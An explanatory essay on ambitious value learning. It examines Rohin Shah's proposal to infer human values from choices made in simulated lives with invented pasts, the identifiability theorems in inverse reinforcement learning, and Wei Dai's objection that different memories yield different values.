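# Learning human values from choices in simulated lives with invented pasts

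## The proposal and the terms it needs

Value learning is the attempt to infer people's values from data about what they say and do, so that an AI system can act on those values. The data can include answers to questions, purchases, and commuting routes, but there is never enough of it. In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), Rohin Shah imagined having unlimited data and computing power. Researchers could put a person into a simulated environment of any complexity, give that person fake memories of their life so far, and see what they do, repeating this without limit. Shah asked whether an AI could then learn what the person values.

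Shah, an AI safety researcher, published the post in a series on value learning for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people want. The first version did not mention simulated environments or false memories. In the comments, Wei Dai, another contributor, asked whether by data about human behaviour Shah meant questioning people and observing them in real situations, or putting them in virtual environments of any kind with false memories to match. Dai said the second reading would surprise a lot of people. Shah replied that he did mean the second and added it to the post.

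Shah assumes so much because he separates the problem of defining the behaviour we want from an AI system, which he calls the specification problem, from the problem of getting a system to behave that way. For the definition alone, he allows "hopelessly impractical schemes", provided that the result would let us work out, in theory, what the AI should do. Similarly, pollsters can define public opinion as the answers that every voter would give on the same morning. Nobody can run that poll, but the definition establishes what smaller polls have to approximate.

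Shah calls value learning "ambitious" when it aims to learn one explicit utility function good enough that an AI maximising it with superhuman ability would make the world go better for people than they could themselves. He doubts that anyone could write such a function by hand, because small errors in a specification can lead to bad results. Machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number, so he asks what data would be enough to learn the function.

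### Utility functions, policies and preferences

A utility function gives each outcome or course of events a number, with higher numbers for better ones. Someone looking for a flat uses a crude one when weighing rent against daylight and the journey to work. In Shah's version, the function can depend on history, so the number applies to the whole course of events and not only to its end. For example, the value of a quiet evening at home depends on whether the person had promised to be at a friend's birthday dinner.

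A reward function is a utility function built from numbers attached to single states or actions and added up over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, give chess as a case where everyone knows the rewards: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. In general a person who takes action a in state s collects the reward r(s, a), and a whole sequence of states and actions is worth

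r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Shah does not mind whether the AI learns a utility function or a reward function, as long as it can depend on history. In most technical work rewards depend only on the current state, so this is a real condition.

A policy is the full rule for what a person would do in every situation, given what they remember. For example, part of someone's policy might be to take an umbrella nine times in ten when the forecast is bad and one time in ten when it is good. A policy also includes mistakes. If a man often drives past his motorway exit because he is on the phone, missing the exit is part of his policy, although he presumably rates that outcome low. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay that Shah included in the series, Paul Christiano imagines the complete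 human policy as a lookup table of what someone would do after any sequence of observations. *Alignment Newsletter #31* (Shah, 2018) includes life experiences and memories in the table's inputs. The simulated lives are a way of filling in this table.

A stated preference is one that someone reports when asked, and a revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone chooses. For example, *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), which tests whether AI agents consider animals when they book trips, cites research on tourists who say in surveys that they worry about animal welfare but choose attractions that harm it when they travel. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), stated preferences lean towards ideals, intentions and socially acceptable answers, while revealed preferences come from behaviour under real-world constraints. *AI Revealed Preferences*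 (2026) defines revealed preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. This definition suits Shah's assumption well because a disposition covers choices that a person would make as well as those they have made.

Neither statements nor choices are always the better evidence of what people prefer, but there is some evidence that a few choices can reveal a lot. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI either by writing a prompt or by making choices. As few as two choices predicted a person's preferences as well as the written prompt did. The difference in accuracy between the two methods was largest among people who showed more of the pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais, in which choices between gambles are inconsistent with maximising any expected utility. Participants also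 misjudged which method worked better and often picked the less accurate one. The finding supports learning from behaviour within the range of choices the experiment offered, but it does not show what the same people would choose if they had been brought up differently.

Shah can use both, because he counts what people say and what they do as behaviour in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, his recap of the argument a few posts later. Researchers with access to simulated lives could therefore both watch and question a person, but they would still need a rule for when the person's answers and actions disagree.

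Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard technique for inferring the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches, by trial and error, for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Rawat and Rust, who credit Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with introducing the inverse method in 2000, describe its use in Google Maps. Engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimate improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. As far as Rawat and Rust know, this is the largest published real-world use of the technique.

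Much of this work aims to imitate people, which can at best match their performance, while ambitious value learning has to surpass it. The work also assumes that a reward function describes people's preferences well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the same assumption underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training, and direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on people's comparisons between answers. Shah shares this common assumption, and says he makes it by fiat to see where it leads.

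### Why ordinary data fall short

Distributional shift is a change between the situations in which something was learned and those in which it is used. For example, a driver who learned in Seville will brake too late during a first winter in Tromsø, because habits that were sound in Seville are wrong on ice. AI systems are prone to the same problem. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* cites Kutasov and colleagues (2026), who found that the usual training on human feedback in chat did not work reliably outside the training conditions. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents did better and shaped behaviour both in chat and when the models acted as agents.

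The same problem affects a utility function that an AI learns from the historical record. Rawat and Rust give a small-scale example. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past sales are a poor guide to how Danes would behave under a low one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) used a model of how people buy and trade cars to estimate preferences from behaviour under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do at other rates. Their results favoured a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol, but the predictions for unobserved rates depend on the model.

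A powerful AI could bring about situations in which no researcher has ever watched people choose. For example, people might live for several centuries, or belong to a society in which nobody needs to work. An AI that relied on ordinary data would have to extrapolate from very different lives. The data would have large gaps even without exotic futures. A life with only forty either-or turning points has about a trillion possible pasts (2^40), and each person lives through one.

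Under Shah's assumption, the AI observes what people do in a situation instead of extrapolating to it. If it needs data on how somebody would act in a society without work, the researchers simulate one and put the person in it. This is why Dai's request for clarification mattered. He could not see how data from real situations alone would justify ignoring distributional shift.

### Why the person needs a past

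Besides building the world, the researchers must give the person in it memories of growing up there. Suppose a bookkeeper from Leeds wakes up in a city where nobody has worked for two hundred years. On the first day she looks for a telephone, a way home and someone to explain what has happened. An observer would learn how she copes with a shock, but very little about how she would want to live in the city if it had always been her home. A constructed history is a past that a person remembers or believes in but did not live.

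Memories also contain much of what people need to make ordinary decisions, such as what money buys, whom to trust and which promises they still have to keep. Without them, many choices would be close to guesses. Shah's utility function can also depend on history, so the same act can have different utilities after different pasts, as with the evening at home and the birthday dinner.

Inventing a person's past would also help researchers distinguish her preferences from her beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe people as choosing according to what they believe their actions will bring, and an observer who sees only the choice can confuse a belief with a preference. A woman who refuses to board a ferry may dislike the sea, or she may think the ferry leaks. Researchers who had written her memories would know what she had heard about the ferry. They could change that memory, run the scene again and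 see whether she boards.

### What the assumption sets aside

With data and computing power of this order, Shah says, we can ignore several things that would probably cause trouble in practice. He lists three:

- The AI might use its utility function to choose actions before the function has converged, that is, while further data would still change it substantially.
- Distributional shift might make the learned function invalid.
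- Local minima might prevent the AI from learning a good utility function, or from optimising the learned one correctly. A local minimum is a solution that every small change makes worse although a much better one exists elsewhere, like a hollow on a hillside that a walker in fog takes for the valley floor.

An AI with unlimited time and computing power could avoid premature use by waiting for the data, and local minima by examining every candidate. Distributional shift would remain, however many records of the same kind it collected, because solving it takes records from the unfamiliar situations themselves. The simulated worlds and constructed histories are mainly there to provide those records. Dai objected to this part of the proposal because people with other pasts may have other values.

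Shah wrote in the comments that he considered the goal hard to reach and "probably not what we should be aiming for", and that he would make this case largely through other people's posts. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* sets out the reasoning. To do better than people, an AI must know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, so it needs a mistake model, an assumption about where and how people's choices fail to reflect their values. A simple one would count eating crisps at midnight as a mistake if the person regrets it at breakfast. Christiano calls the mistake model "the main affair", because a perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour only lets an AI mimic that person perfectly. Shah's recap adds that an AI cannot infer both the mistakes and the utility function from behaviour without extra assumptions, and that any mistake model simple enough to write down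 will be wrong about creatures as complicated as people. He allows that an imperfect utility function might still be good enough, but in the comments on the recap he says he leans towards thinking that an AI that maximises an explicit utility function is the wrong framework altogether.

The unrealistic assumption of unlimited data helps Shah's argument. Any obstacle that remains under that assumption will also remain when data are scarce, so Shah can show that the difficulty does not come from a lack of observations. But even if the scheme worked with unlimited simulated lives, it would remain unclear whether anything like it could work with the data researchers can collect.

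### Notation

Let m stand for everything that a person remembers or believes about their past, whether they lived it or not, and let e stand for the environment in which they now have to act. A policy π gives the chance of each action a under those conditions:

π(a | m, e)

The vertical bar means "given". For any fixed m and e, the chances of all the available actions add up to 1. In Rawat and Rust's terms, m and e together make up the state s. The notation separates them because the proposal lets researchers set each one separately, although for most purposes they would choose memories that fit the world.

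Suppose a person must accept or refuse a job abroad. The offer, the salary and the city belong to e. The person remembers a childhood move, which went badly in one run (m) and happily in another (m′). Researchers might find that π(accept | m, e) = 0.2 and π(accept | m′, e) = 0.7 (the figures are invented). To estimate either number, they would have to return the person to the same memories and the same offer many times and count the acceptances. In real life, the person has only one past and decides only once. The two numbers could differ because the memories change what the person expects from a move, or because they change what the person cares about. Dai's objection concerns the second possibility.

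## The view that enough designed worlds would reveal a person's values

The best formal case for Shah's scheme comes from research on inverse reinforcement learning in which the observer can change the environment. Behaviour in one environment never determines a reward function, but several theorems show that behaviour in a few well-chosen environments does, if the observer already knows how the person turns values into choices.

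### Why one world is not enough

In this literature an environment is a decision problem with the rewards left out. It consists of the possible states, the actions open to the person, and the chance that each action in each state leads to each other state. Ng and Russell found the condition that a reward function must meet to explain what someone does in an environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for rewards that depend only on the state. Let R list the reward of every state. Let P_π hold the chances of moving between states when the person follows the policy π, and P_a the same chances when the person always takes action a. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

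(P_π − P_a)(I − βP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix and β discounts later rewards, as before. The product (I − βP_π)⁻¹R gives the total reward that the person can expect from each state onwards. The first bracket compares where the person's own action leads with where a would lead. The condition therefore means that the person could never gain by switching to some other action for one step.

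Many reward functions pass this test for any given behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, because someone who values nothing loses nothing by any action. Amin and Singh also give a less trivial example, in which an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps a second square, y, has a smaller reward that the agent collects whenever a shortest path to x runs through it. Watching more walks in the same maze can't show which explanation is right. But if the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y no more than four, and the agent then heads for y, the second explanation is right.

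### Differences that never affect a choice

Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they make the same policies optimal in every possible environment. Adding the same number to every state's reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes which policies are optimal. Any non-constant reward function can therefore be rescaled so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Amin and Singh prove that two such functions are behaviourally equivalent exactly when they match after this rescaling.

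Amin and Singh then separate two kinds of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability covers the choice of scale and the fact that a constant reward fits any behaviour. It never goes away, but they consider it superficial. They count a method as successful if it finds the right reward function, on the 0-to-1 scale, for everyone who is not indifferent between all states. Experimental unidentifiability is the kind in the maze, where two reward functions predict the same behaviour in this environment but would predict different behaviour in another. A learner who can choose the environments can remove it completely.

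### Measuring a value by halving

Suppose a retired teacher has to move to one of three homes. The worst is a flat above a nightclub, which has value 0 on her scale, and the best is a cottage on the coast, which has value 1. A bungalow near her sister falls in between, with an unknown value r. The researchers build a world in which she can either have the bungalow for certain or take a gamble that gives her the cottage with probability p and the flat otherwise. The gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p on average, so if she maximises expected reward, she takes the bungalow when r is greater than p and gambles when r is smaller.

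The researchers start with p = 0.5 and each time set p to the middle of the range that remains. If r is really 0.6, the search goes like this:

| Step | Chance p of the cottage | Her choice | Range left for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | bungalow | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | gamble | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | gamble | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | bungalow | 0.5625 to 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.6006 | gamble | 0.5996 to 0.6006 |

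Each choice halves the range, so ten of them fix r to within 1/1024.

Amin and Singh use the same search for a larger number of states, d. The learner first finds the best state by a knockout tournament. Each environment lets the person choose between the two states in each of up to d/2 pairs, which eliminates half the remaining candidates, so about log₂ d environments are enough. A second tournament finds the worst state. The learner then offers the gamble between best and worst in all the remaining states at once, with a separate p for each, so each environment halves every range. The number of environments needed to bring every error below ε grows only as log(d/ε).

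The number of environments needed grows logarithmically with the number of states, so even a huge number of states requires few environments. If each of the trillion possible pasts in a life with forty turning points counted as a state, two tournaments of 40 rounds and ten halvings would take 90 environments. But the observer must know what the person would do in every state, up to a trillion choices in each environment. Amin and Singh call this learner omnipotent and consider it unrealistic. Shah assumes unlimited data and simulation, which would give the observer almost exactly these powers, so Amin and Singh's theorem is the closest thing to a proof that his scheme could work.

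### When two worlds are enough

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, need fewer environments because they assume that people choose with some randomness. In their model, the chance of an action rises exponentially with its value, which includes everything it leads to later. A number λ sets how random the choices are. If the cottage is worth 0.2 more than the bungalow and λ is 0.1, the person picks the cottage about 88 times in 100. These frequencies contain information about how much better one option is than the other. That information is lost as λ approaches zero, because the person then always picks the best option.

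Even so, a single environment leaves a lot open. Let T(s′|s, a) be the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can pick any number v(s) for each state, and the reward function

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − β Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

will produce exactly the observed policy, where the sum runs over all next states s′. The number v(s) is the value of being in state s with all its future rewards included, and behaviour does not fix it. Counting shows why. With 100 states and five actions, the reward function has 500 entries. The five chances in each state add up to 1, so the observer learns only four independent numbers per state, 400 in all. One free number per state is left over.

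The observer cannot tell whether people do something because they enjoy it or because of what they hope to get later. A student who revises every evening may like revising, or may hate it and want the qualification. If the researchers put him in a world where his course has no exam, and he still revises, it becomes more likely that he likes revising.

Two environments give two expressions for the same reward function, each with its own unknown values. Setting these expressions equal gives 500 equations for 200 unknowns in the example. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, the equations either determine the reward function up to one added constant or have no solution, in which case no single reward function explains both sets of choices. The scale of the rewards is fixed because the observer knows λ and can use the randomness in the choices as a unit of measurement.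 A change in how much the person discounts the future can sometimes replace a change in the environment. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated choice frequencies can cause large errors in the rewards.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to calculate whether two environments differ enough to identify a reward function. For each action, they place I − β₁T₁ and I − β₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ are the action's transition tables in the two environments and β₁ and β₂ are the discount factors. They then stack the results for all actions into one matrix. With n states, the reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning 2n − 1 independent columns. Researchers could therefore check whether a pair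 of simulated worlds differs enough before anyone enters them.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward function if some part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the person's actions. An observer could add a bonus to the reward for every sunny day without changing any prediction of the person's choices, because nobody can affect the weather.

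A person's past appears to be a variable of this kind. Nothing the teacher does at seventy alters whether she grew up by the sea. An observer could assign extra value to every moment of the lives with seaside childhoods and still predict all her choices within each life. From the records, the observer could learn what she wants given each childhood, but not which childhood is better to have had. This gap would matter for an AI that influenced how children grow up, though an AI that only helped adults could ignore it. To learn which past is better, the researchers would need worlds in which people can exchange one past for another, which Amin and Singh's omnipotent learner is free to build.

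### Choosing from a limited set of worlds

Later work gives the designer less power. Amin and Singh themselves tested a learner who could only put up walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best method that used a single maze misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. When the learner picked each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error fell to about 0.27 after 25 mazes, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of picking mazes at random.

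Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose each new environment to be one where the current estimate would do worst. One of their mazes has three goals and some lava squares to avoid. A person who starts from the same place each time walks to the nearest goal, so an observer who never moves the walls never learns about the other two.

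Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added guarantees about how many demonstrations such a method needs. Their learner chooses from a fixed list of environments. After a warm-up, its error across the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however long the list is. In tests on sets of 100 random mazes, a version without the warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that went through the mazes in turn did with 100. The active learner often chose mazes in which no goal was reachable. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the ordinary squares had the same reward.

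Villin and colleagues' bound for environments outside the list includes an error that more demonstrations cannot remove. This error comes from aspects of the reward that none of the listed environments reveals, which supports Shah's decision to allow worlds of any kind. The experiments are weaker evidence about people, because the experts in Amin and Singh's tests and in Villin and colleagues' tests were programs that followed the assumed rule of choice exactly.

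### What the theorems take for granted

All these results assume that one reward function explains the person's behaviour in every environment. If new memories change what the person cares about, as Dai suspected, the observer is combining measurements of different things. Cao and colleagues' equations might then have no solution, which would at least alert the observer to the problem.

The usual methods also assume that the person's policy is settled. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and tries to infer the reward function of someone who is still learning how to get what they want. It makes weaker assumptions about the learner than the usual one, that people choose optimally apart from some noise. Constructed histories should reduce the problem, because a person who remembers growing up in a world has less to learn about it.

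The most demanding assumption is that the teacher makes no mistakes, which in the halving search means that she maximises expected reward. Suppose instead that the bungalow is worth 0.6 to her but gambling frightens her, so she refuses any gamble with less than a 0.8 chance of the cottage. The search will return 0.8 for r. Her answers cannot reveal the error, because every possible sequence of ten answers fits some value of r. People who show the Allais pattern, which Ellis and Huang measured in their experiment, also fail to maximise expected reward.

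0.8 may be the right answer. If she hates suspense, a gamble is worse for her than its odds alone would make it, and an AI should respect that. If she misjudges odds, the AI should correct for her mistake. Her ten choices are the same in both cases, so the researchers have to decide between the two explanations on other grounds.

Such a decision is a mistake model, and the simplest one assumes that people make no mistakes. Cao and colleagues, and Villin and colleagues, assume that people make mistakes at random, and make them less often the more reward they would lose. Researchers call this noisy or Boltzmann rationality. Getting λ wrong does limited harm here. An observer who assumes twice the true λ will infer rewards that are all double their true size, but the best option stays the same. Systematic mistakes do more damage. If the driver who talks on the phone misses his motorway exit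 on three days out of five, noisy rationality implies that he slightly prefers to miss it. Owain Evans and colleagues (2015) therefore modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred the biases and the preferences together.

### Opposite values behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without any mistake model. They represent a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner. The planner is a complete mistake model that includes all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness, and it turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits a person if applying p to R gives that person's policy.

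They assume the observer knows the complete policy and the environment perfectly. Even then, every reward function is compatible with the policy, because for any reward function R there is a planner that turns R into that policy. One such planner ignores R and always produces the observed policy. The state can include the whole history so far, so the result covers Christiano's lookup table and everything that simulated lives could add to it.

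The teacher's choices between the bungalow and the gamble have at least these readings:

- She is rational and gives the flat, the bungalow and the cottage the values 0, 0.6 and 1.
- She is anti-rational, meaning that she always picks what is worst by her own values, and her values are 0, −0.6 and −1.
- She is indifferent to all three homes and has a fixed habit of taking the bungalow whenever p is below 0.6.

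An AI that adopted the second reading and acted on it competently would put her in the flat above the nightclub. More gambles cannot show which reading is right, because all three predict the same answer to each one. The driver's behavior has a similar set of readings. In one, he is perfectly rational and his reward is for doing whatever he does, so he wanted to miss the exit each time he missed it.

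When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They argue that preferring simplicity does not help here. Running a planner on a reward function produces the policy and takes very little extra code, so no pair of planner and reward function can be much simpler than the policy. But a short program can also turn the policy into any of the absurd pairs, such as the indifferent person with a fixed habit, so these pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.

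A sensible pair must contain more, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number tends to affect a judgement. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues (2004), the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner would have to specify how strong the effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that every sensible pair is complicated. They say that a formal definition of "sensible" would probably already solve the problem.

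The result about opposite values does not depend on the conjecture. A program can turn any pair into its anti-rational counterpart just by adding one minus sign to the reward function and another to the planner. Simplicity therefore does not distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. The measure of simplicity does depend on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program, but they would need to know the sensible pair first.

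This kind of ambiguity is harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the theorem, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions, and points out that we could use either. An AI that only predicted the teacher's choices could likewise use any of the three readings, but an AI that acts for her cannot, because the best home for her depends on which reading is right. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to quantify the danger in terms of regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. If any reward function might be the true one, then whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

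This does not contradict the identifiability theorems, because those theorems fix the planner in advance. A small number of designed worlds can be enough if researchers have the right mistake model and the reward function stays the same, but without a mistake model even all possible worlds together are not enough.

### Assuming or learning a mistake model

Armstrong and Mindermann think the solution is to add assumptions. People routinely judge each other's aims and errors and often agree, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they include a view of what counts as acting reasonably. They hope a minimal set would let an AI infer the rest from data. Most people would accept, for example, that the teacher does not consistently choose what she hates. That assumption would rule out the anti-rational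 reading, but it would not show whether her fear of gambling is a mistake.

So the assumptions must be detailed, and the evidence about detailed assumptions is discouraging. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which studies how to infer rewards from badly flawed behaviour, cites a proof by Skalse and Abate (2022) that a wrong model of a person's mistakes almost always leads to a wrong reward function. It also cites a theoretical result that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a brake, even arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

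Villin and colleagues (2026) have a more reassuring result. Their guarantees still hold when the expert does not follow the assumed rule, for example because the assumed λ is wrong, but with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. The two findings are compatible because an inferred reward function can be far from the true one and still lead to nearly the same actions in the environments that matter. But the bound is weakest for people who make serious mistakes, whom an AI with the right values could help most. It is therefore better suited to a robot that learns from a skilled operator than to ambitious value learning, which has to improve on what people do.

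Researchers can also try to learn the mistake model from data. *Supervised Reward Inference* trains a system to go directly from behaviour to rewards, without assuming that the behaviour is good. But supervised training needs examples for which the right answer is known. In a maze, the experimenter decides where the prize is, but nobody can look up how much a retired teacher truly values a bungalow. Whoever labels such examples has to judge what the people in them really want, so the labels still depend on normative assumptions.

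Another proposal is to keep the AI uncertain about the person's utility function. In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, the AI learns about this function by interacting with the person. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether the person has one. Amin and Singh's definition of success has a similar limit, since it accepts any answer for someone who is indifferent to everything. Their method would still return a reward function for a person who acts from habit.

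### Evidence from speech and the brain

The teacher could tell the researchers that she would hate the flat. But Shah counts what people say as behaviour, so the complete policy already contains the answer she would give to any question. On the anti-rational reading, her answers also work against her values. To use them as evidence, the researchers must assume that she mostly means what she says and knows what she wants. This assumption is reasonable, and probably the one people rely on most when they judge each other, but it is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

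Brain recordings are different because they are not part of the policy. Two mechanisms can produce the same choices, and a recording might show which one is at work. If the teacher's brain represented each home and compared them before she answered, that would be evidence against the view that she only has a habit. It would be harder to rule out that she has the opposite values. A researcher who finds a signal that is strongest for the cottage still has to decide whether it measures how much the teacher likes or dislikes each home. The natural way to decide is to see which homes she chooses, which assumes that people tend to choose what they like.

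If the researchers accept that the teacher means what she says, they can ask her which of her own choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that her answers would be stable. They cite Slovic and Tversky (1974), in which people disagreed about the rational choice in Allais's gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of the questions can also affect how people assess their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own rationality depend on which history they have had, so a different past might lead the teacher to call different choices mistakes.

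## The objection that a different past makes different values

Wei Dai objected that the people in the simulated lives would have problems with distributional shift themselves. He made the point in the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*. In steps, the argument is:

1. To act well in unfamiliar situations, the AI needs records of what people choose in them.
2. Those records are informative only if the people remember lives that fit the situations.
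3. Experiences shape values, so someone who remembers a different life will have different values.
4. Records collected under different memories therefore describe people with different values.
5. An AI cannot combine such records into one complete and consistent utility function.

The first two steps are the reasons for inventing memories, so the memories meant to deal with distributional shift also cause the problem. To learn how the bookkeeper from Leeds would live in a city without work, the researchers have to give her memories of a childhood there. The more thoroughly they do this, the less reason they have to think that the woman making the choices still has the bookkeeper's values.

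Step 3 is a claim about psychology, and only measurements can show how far experience changes values. The objection also depends on a change in values, because a change in beliefs alone would do no harm. The woman who refuses to board a ferry because she remembers hearing about a leak wants to stay alive with or without that memory, so the same utility function explains why she would refuse with the memory and board without it.

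### Shah's reply

Shah answered that he did not plan to address the issue in his series. He added that if different experiences do give people different values, the search for the true human utility function is doomed, and so is every other plan in which an AI optimises expected utility. He used "the true human utility function" to mean a single function that would lead to the best outcome if an AI maximised it perfectly.

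This reply suggests that giving up simulated lives would not help, though it does not defend them. An AI that learned only from diaries and opinion polls would also be learning from people with different pasts, and would have to turn their values into one function. Dai thought the situation might be less bad than Shah said, and both suggested repairs that start from the person's present self and real memories.

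Another commenter thought it trivially true that he would have been a different person in many alternative histories. He might have different values, for example, if he had read Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, before reading the ethicist Peter Singer. If we start from the present person, those alternative histories no longer matter. But Shah thought the problem continues into the future. A person's considered goals may depend on which of two convincing moral arguments they happen to hear.

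Shah also argued that a suitable utility function exists even if people contradict themselves. In theory, we could rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best one and find a function that makes it optimal. But people with different pasts may rank the sequences differently.

### One teacher with two pasts

The retired teacher's choice of home shows where the conflict arises. Suppose the researchers run it with two invented pasts. In past A, she grew up in a crowded house and has always liked company. In past B, she went to boarding school at seven and learned to enjoy being alone. In both, she knows her sister would visit most days if she took the bungalow. The flat is still worth 0 to her and the cottage 1, but the bungalow is worth 0.8 with past A and 0.3 with past B.

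She chooses between the bungalow and a gamble that gives her the cottage with probability p = 0.5 and the flat otherwise. With past A she takes the bungalow, because its value to her is 0.8, which is more than 0.5, and with past B she gambles, because its value is only 0.3. No single value r for the bungalow can explain both choices, because r would have to be both above and below 0.5. The same conflict arises for every p between 0.3 and 0.8, and further gambles would only measure it more precisely.

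An observer who pooled the records might not notice the conflict. If the researchers used each past equally often, and the observer assumed that people choose with some randomness, the conflict would look like random error. The best estimate of r would be around 0.55, which is not the teacher's value with either past. If the researchers used past A in nine runs out of ten, the estimate would be much closer to 0.8. Whoever selects the pasts would therefore partly decide what values the AI finds.

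### Letting utility depend on memory

The obvious reply is to let the utility of a home depend on what the teacher remembers. Shah's definition allows this because his utility function can depend on history. If U(x, m) is the utility of home x to someone with memories m, then U(bungalow, A) = 0.8 and U(bungalow, B) = 0.3. This single function is consistent with all her choices under both pasts, so step 5 of the objection is wrong if taken literally.

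But her choices determine this function only in part. Amin and Singh showed that choices leave the unit and the zero point of someone's rewards open. They do not discuss memories, so what follows is an inference from their theorem and not a claim of theirs. If nobody ever chooses between one past and another, the theorem applies to each past separately. For each m, the observer can replace U(x, m) with

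aₘ U(x, m) + bₘ

where aₘ is any positive number and bₘ is any number at all, and still predict every choice. Each past has its own unit and its own zero point, and nothing in the records links them.

The missing link matters even for an AI that only helps adults, because the teacher's next ten years will become part of her past too, and the AI may have to plan for them. Suppose it must commit her now to either the bungalow or the even gamble, and thinks the coming years are equally likely to leave her with the tastes of A or B. On the figures above, the bungalow is worth 0.55 on average and the gamble 0.5, so the AI chooses the bungalow. If the unit for past B is doubled, the bungalow is worth 0.6 and the cottage 2 on that past's scale. The function still predicts her own choices perfectly, but the bungalow now averages 0.7 and the gamble 0.75, so the AI chooses the gamble.

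The zero points also matter if the AI can influence which tastes she acquires. Suppose she will live in the bungalow either way. On the original figures, the AI should encourage a taste for company, because 0.8 is more than 0.3. If we add 1 to every utility for past B, it should encourage a taste for solitude, because 1.3 is more than 0.8.

Greaves and Lederman give an example of each kind of comparison. Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, which is a comparison of levels. The difference in well-being between them was also greater than the difference between a child who gets an extra scoop of ice cream and one who does not, which is a comparison of units. Both claims seem plainly true, so there is presumably some way to link different people's scales, but the teacher's choices within each past do not provide it.

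The economist Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, found a closely related mistake in welfare economics. He distinguishes the things that people have preferences about from the things that cause their preferences. In his example, a person's preferences between comfort c and excitement e depend on their age t:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

With 60 units of comfort, 40 of excitement and natural logarithms, U is 3.81 at the age of 30 and 3.93 at 60, which makes it look as if the person would benefit from getting older. But if we divide the function by t/100, it still represents the same preferences at every age, and its value falls from 12.70 to 6.55. Neither version shows whether the person likes ageing. Memories play the same role in Shah's scheme as age does in Broome's example.

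Cao and colleagues use the randomness in people's choices as a unit of measurement. If the teacher chose with the same randomness λ after both pasts, the frequencies of her choices would put both sets of utilities in the same unit. But assuming that λ is the same is itself part of a mistake model. With past B, she might choose more consistently because she cares more about where she lives, or because boarding school made her careful. Even with a common unit, her choices would not determine the zero points of the two scales.

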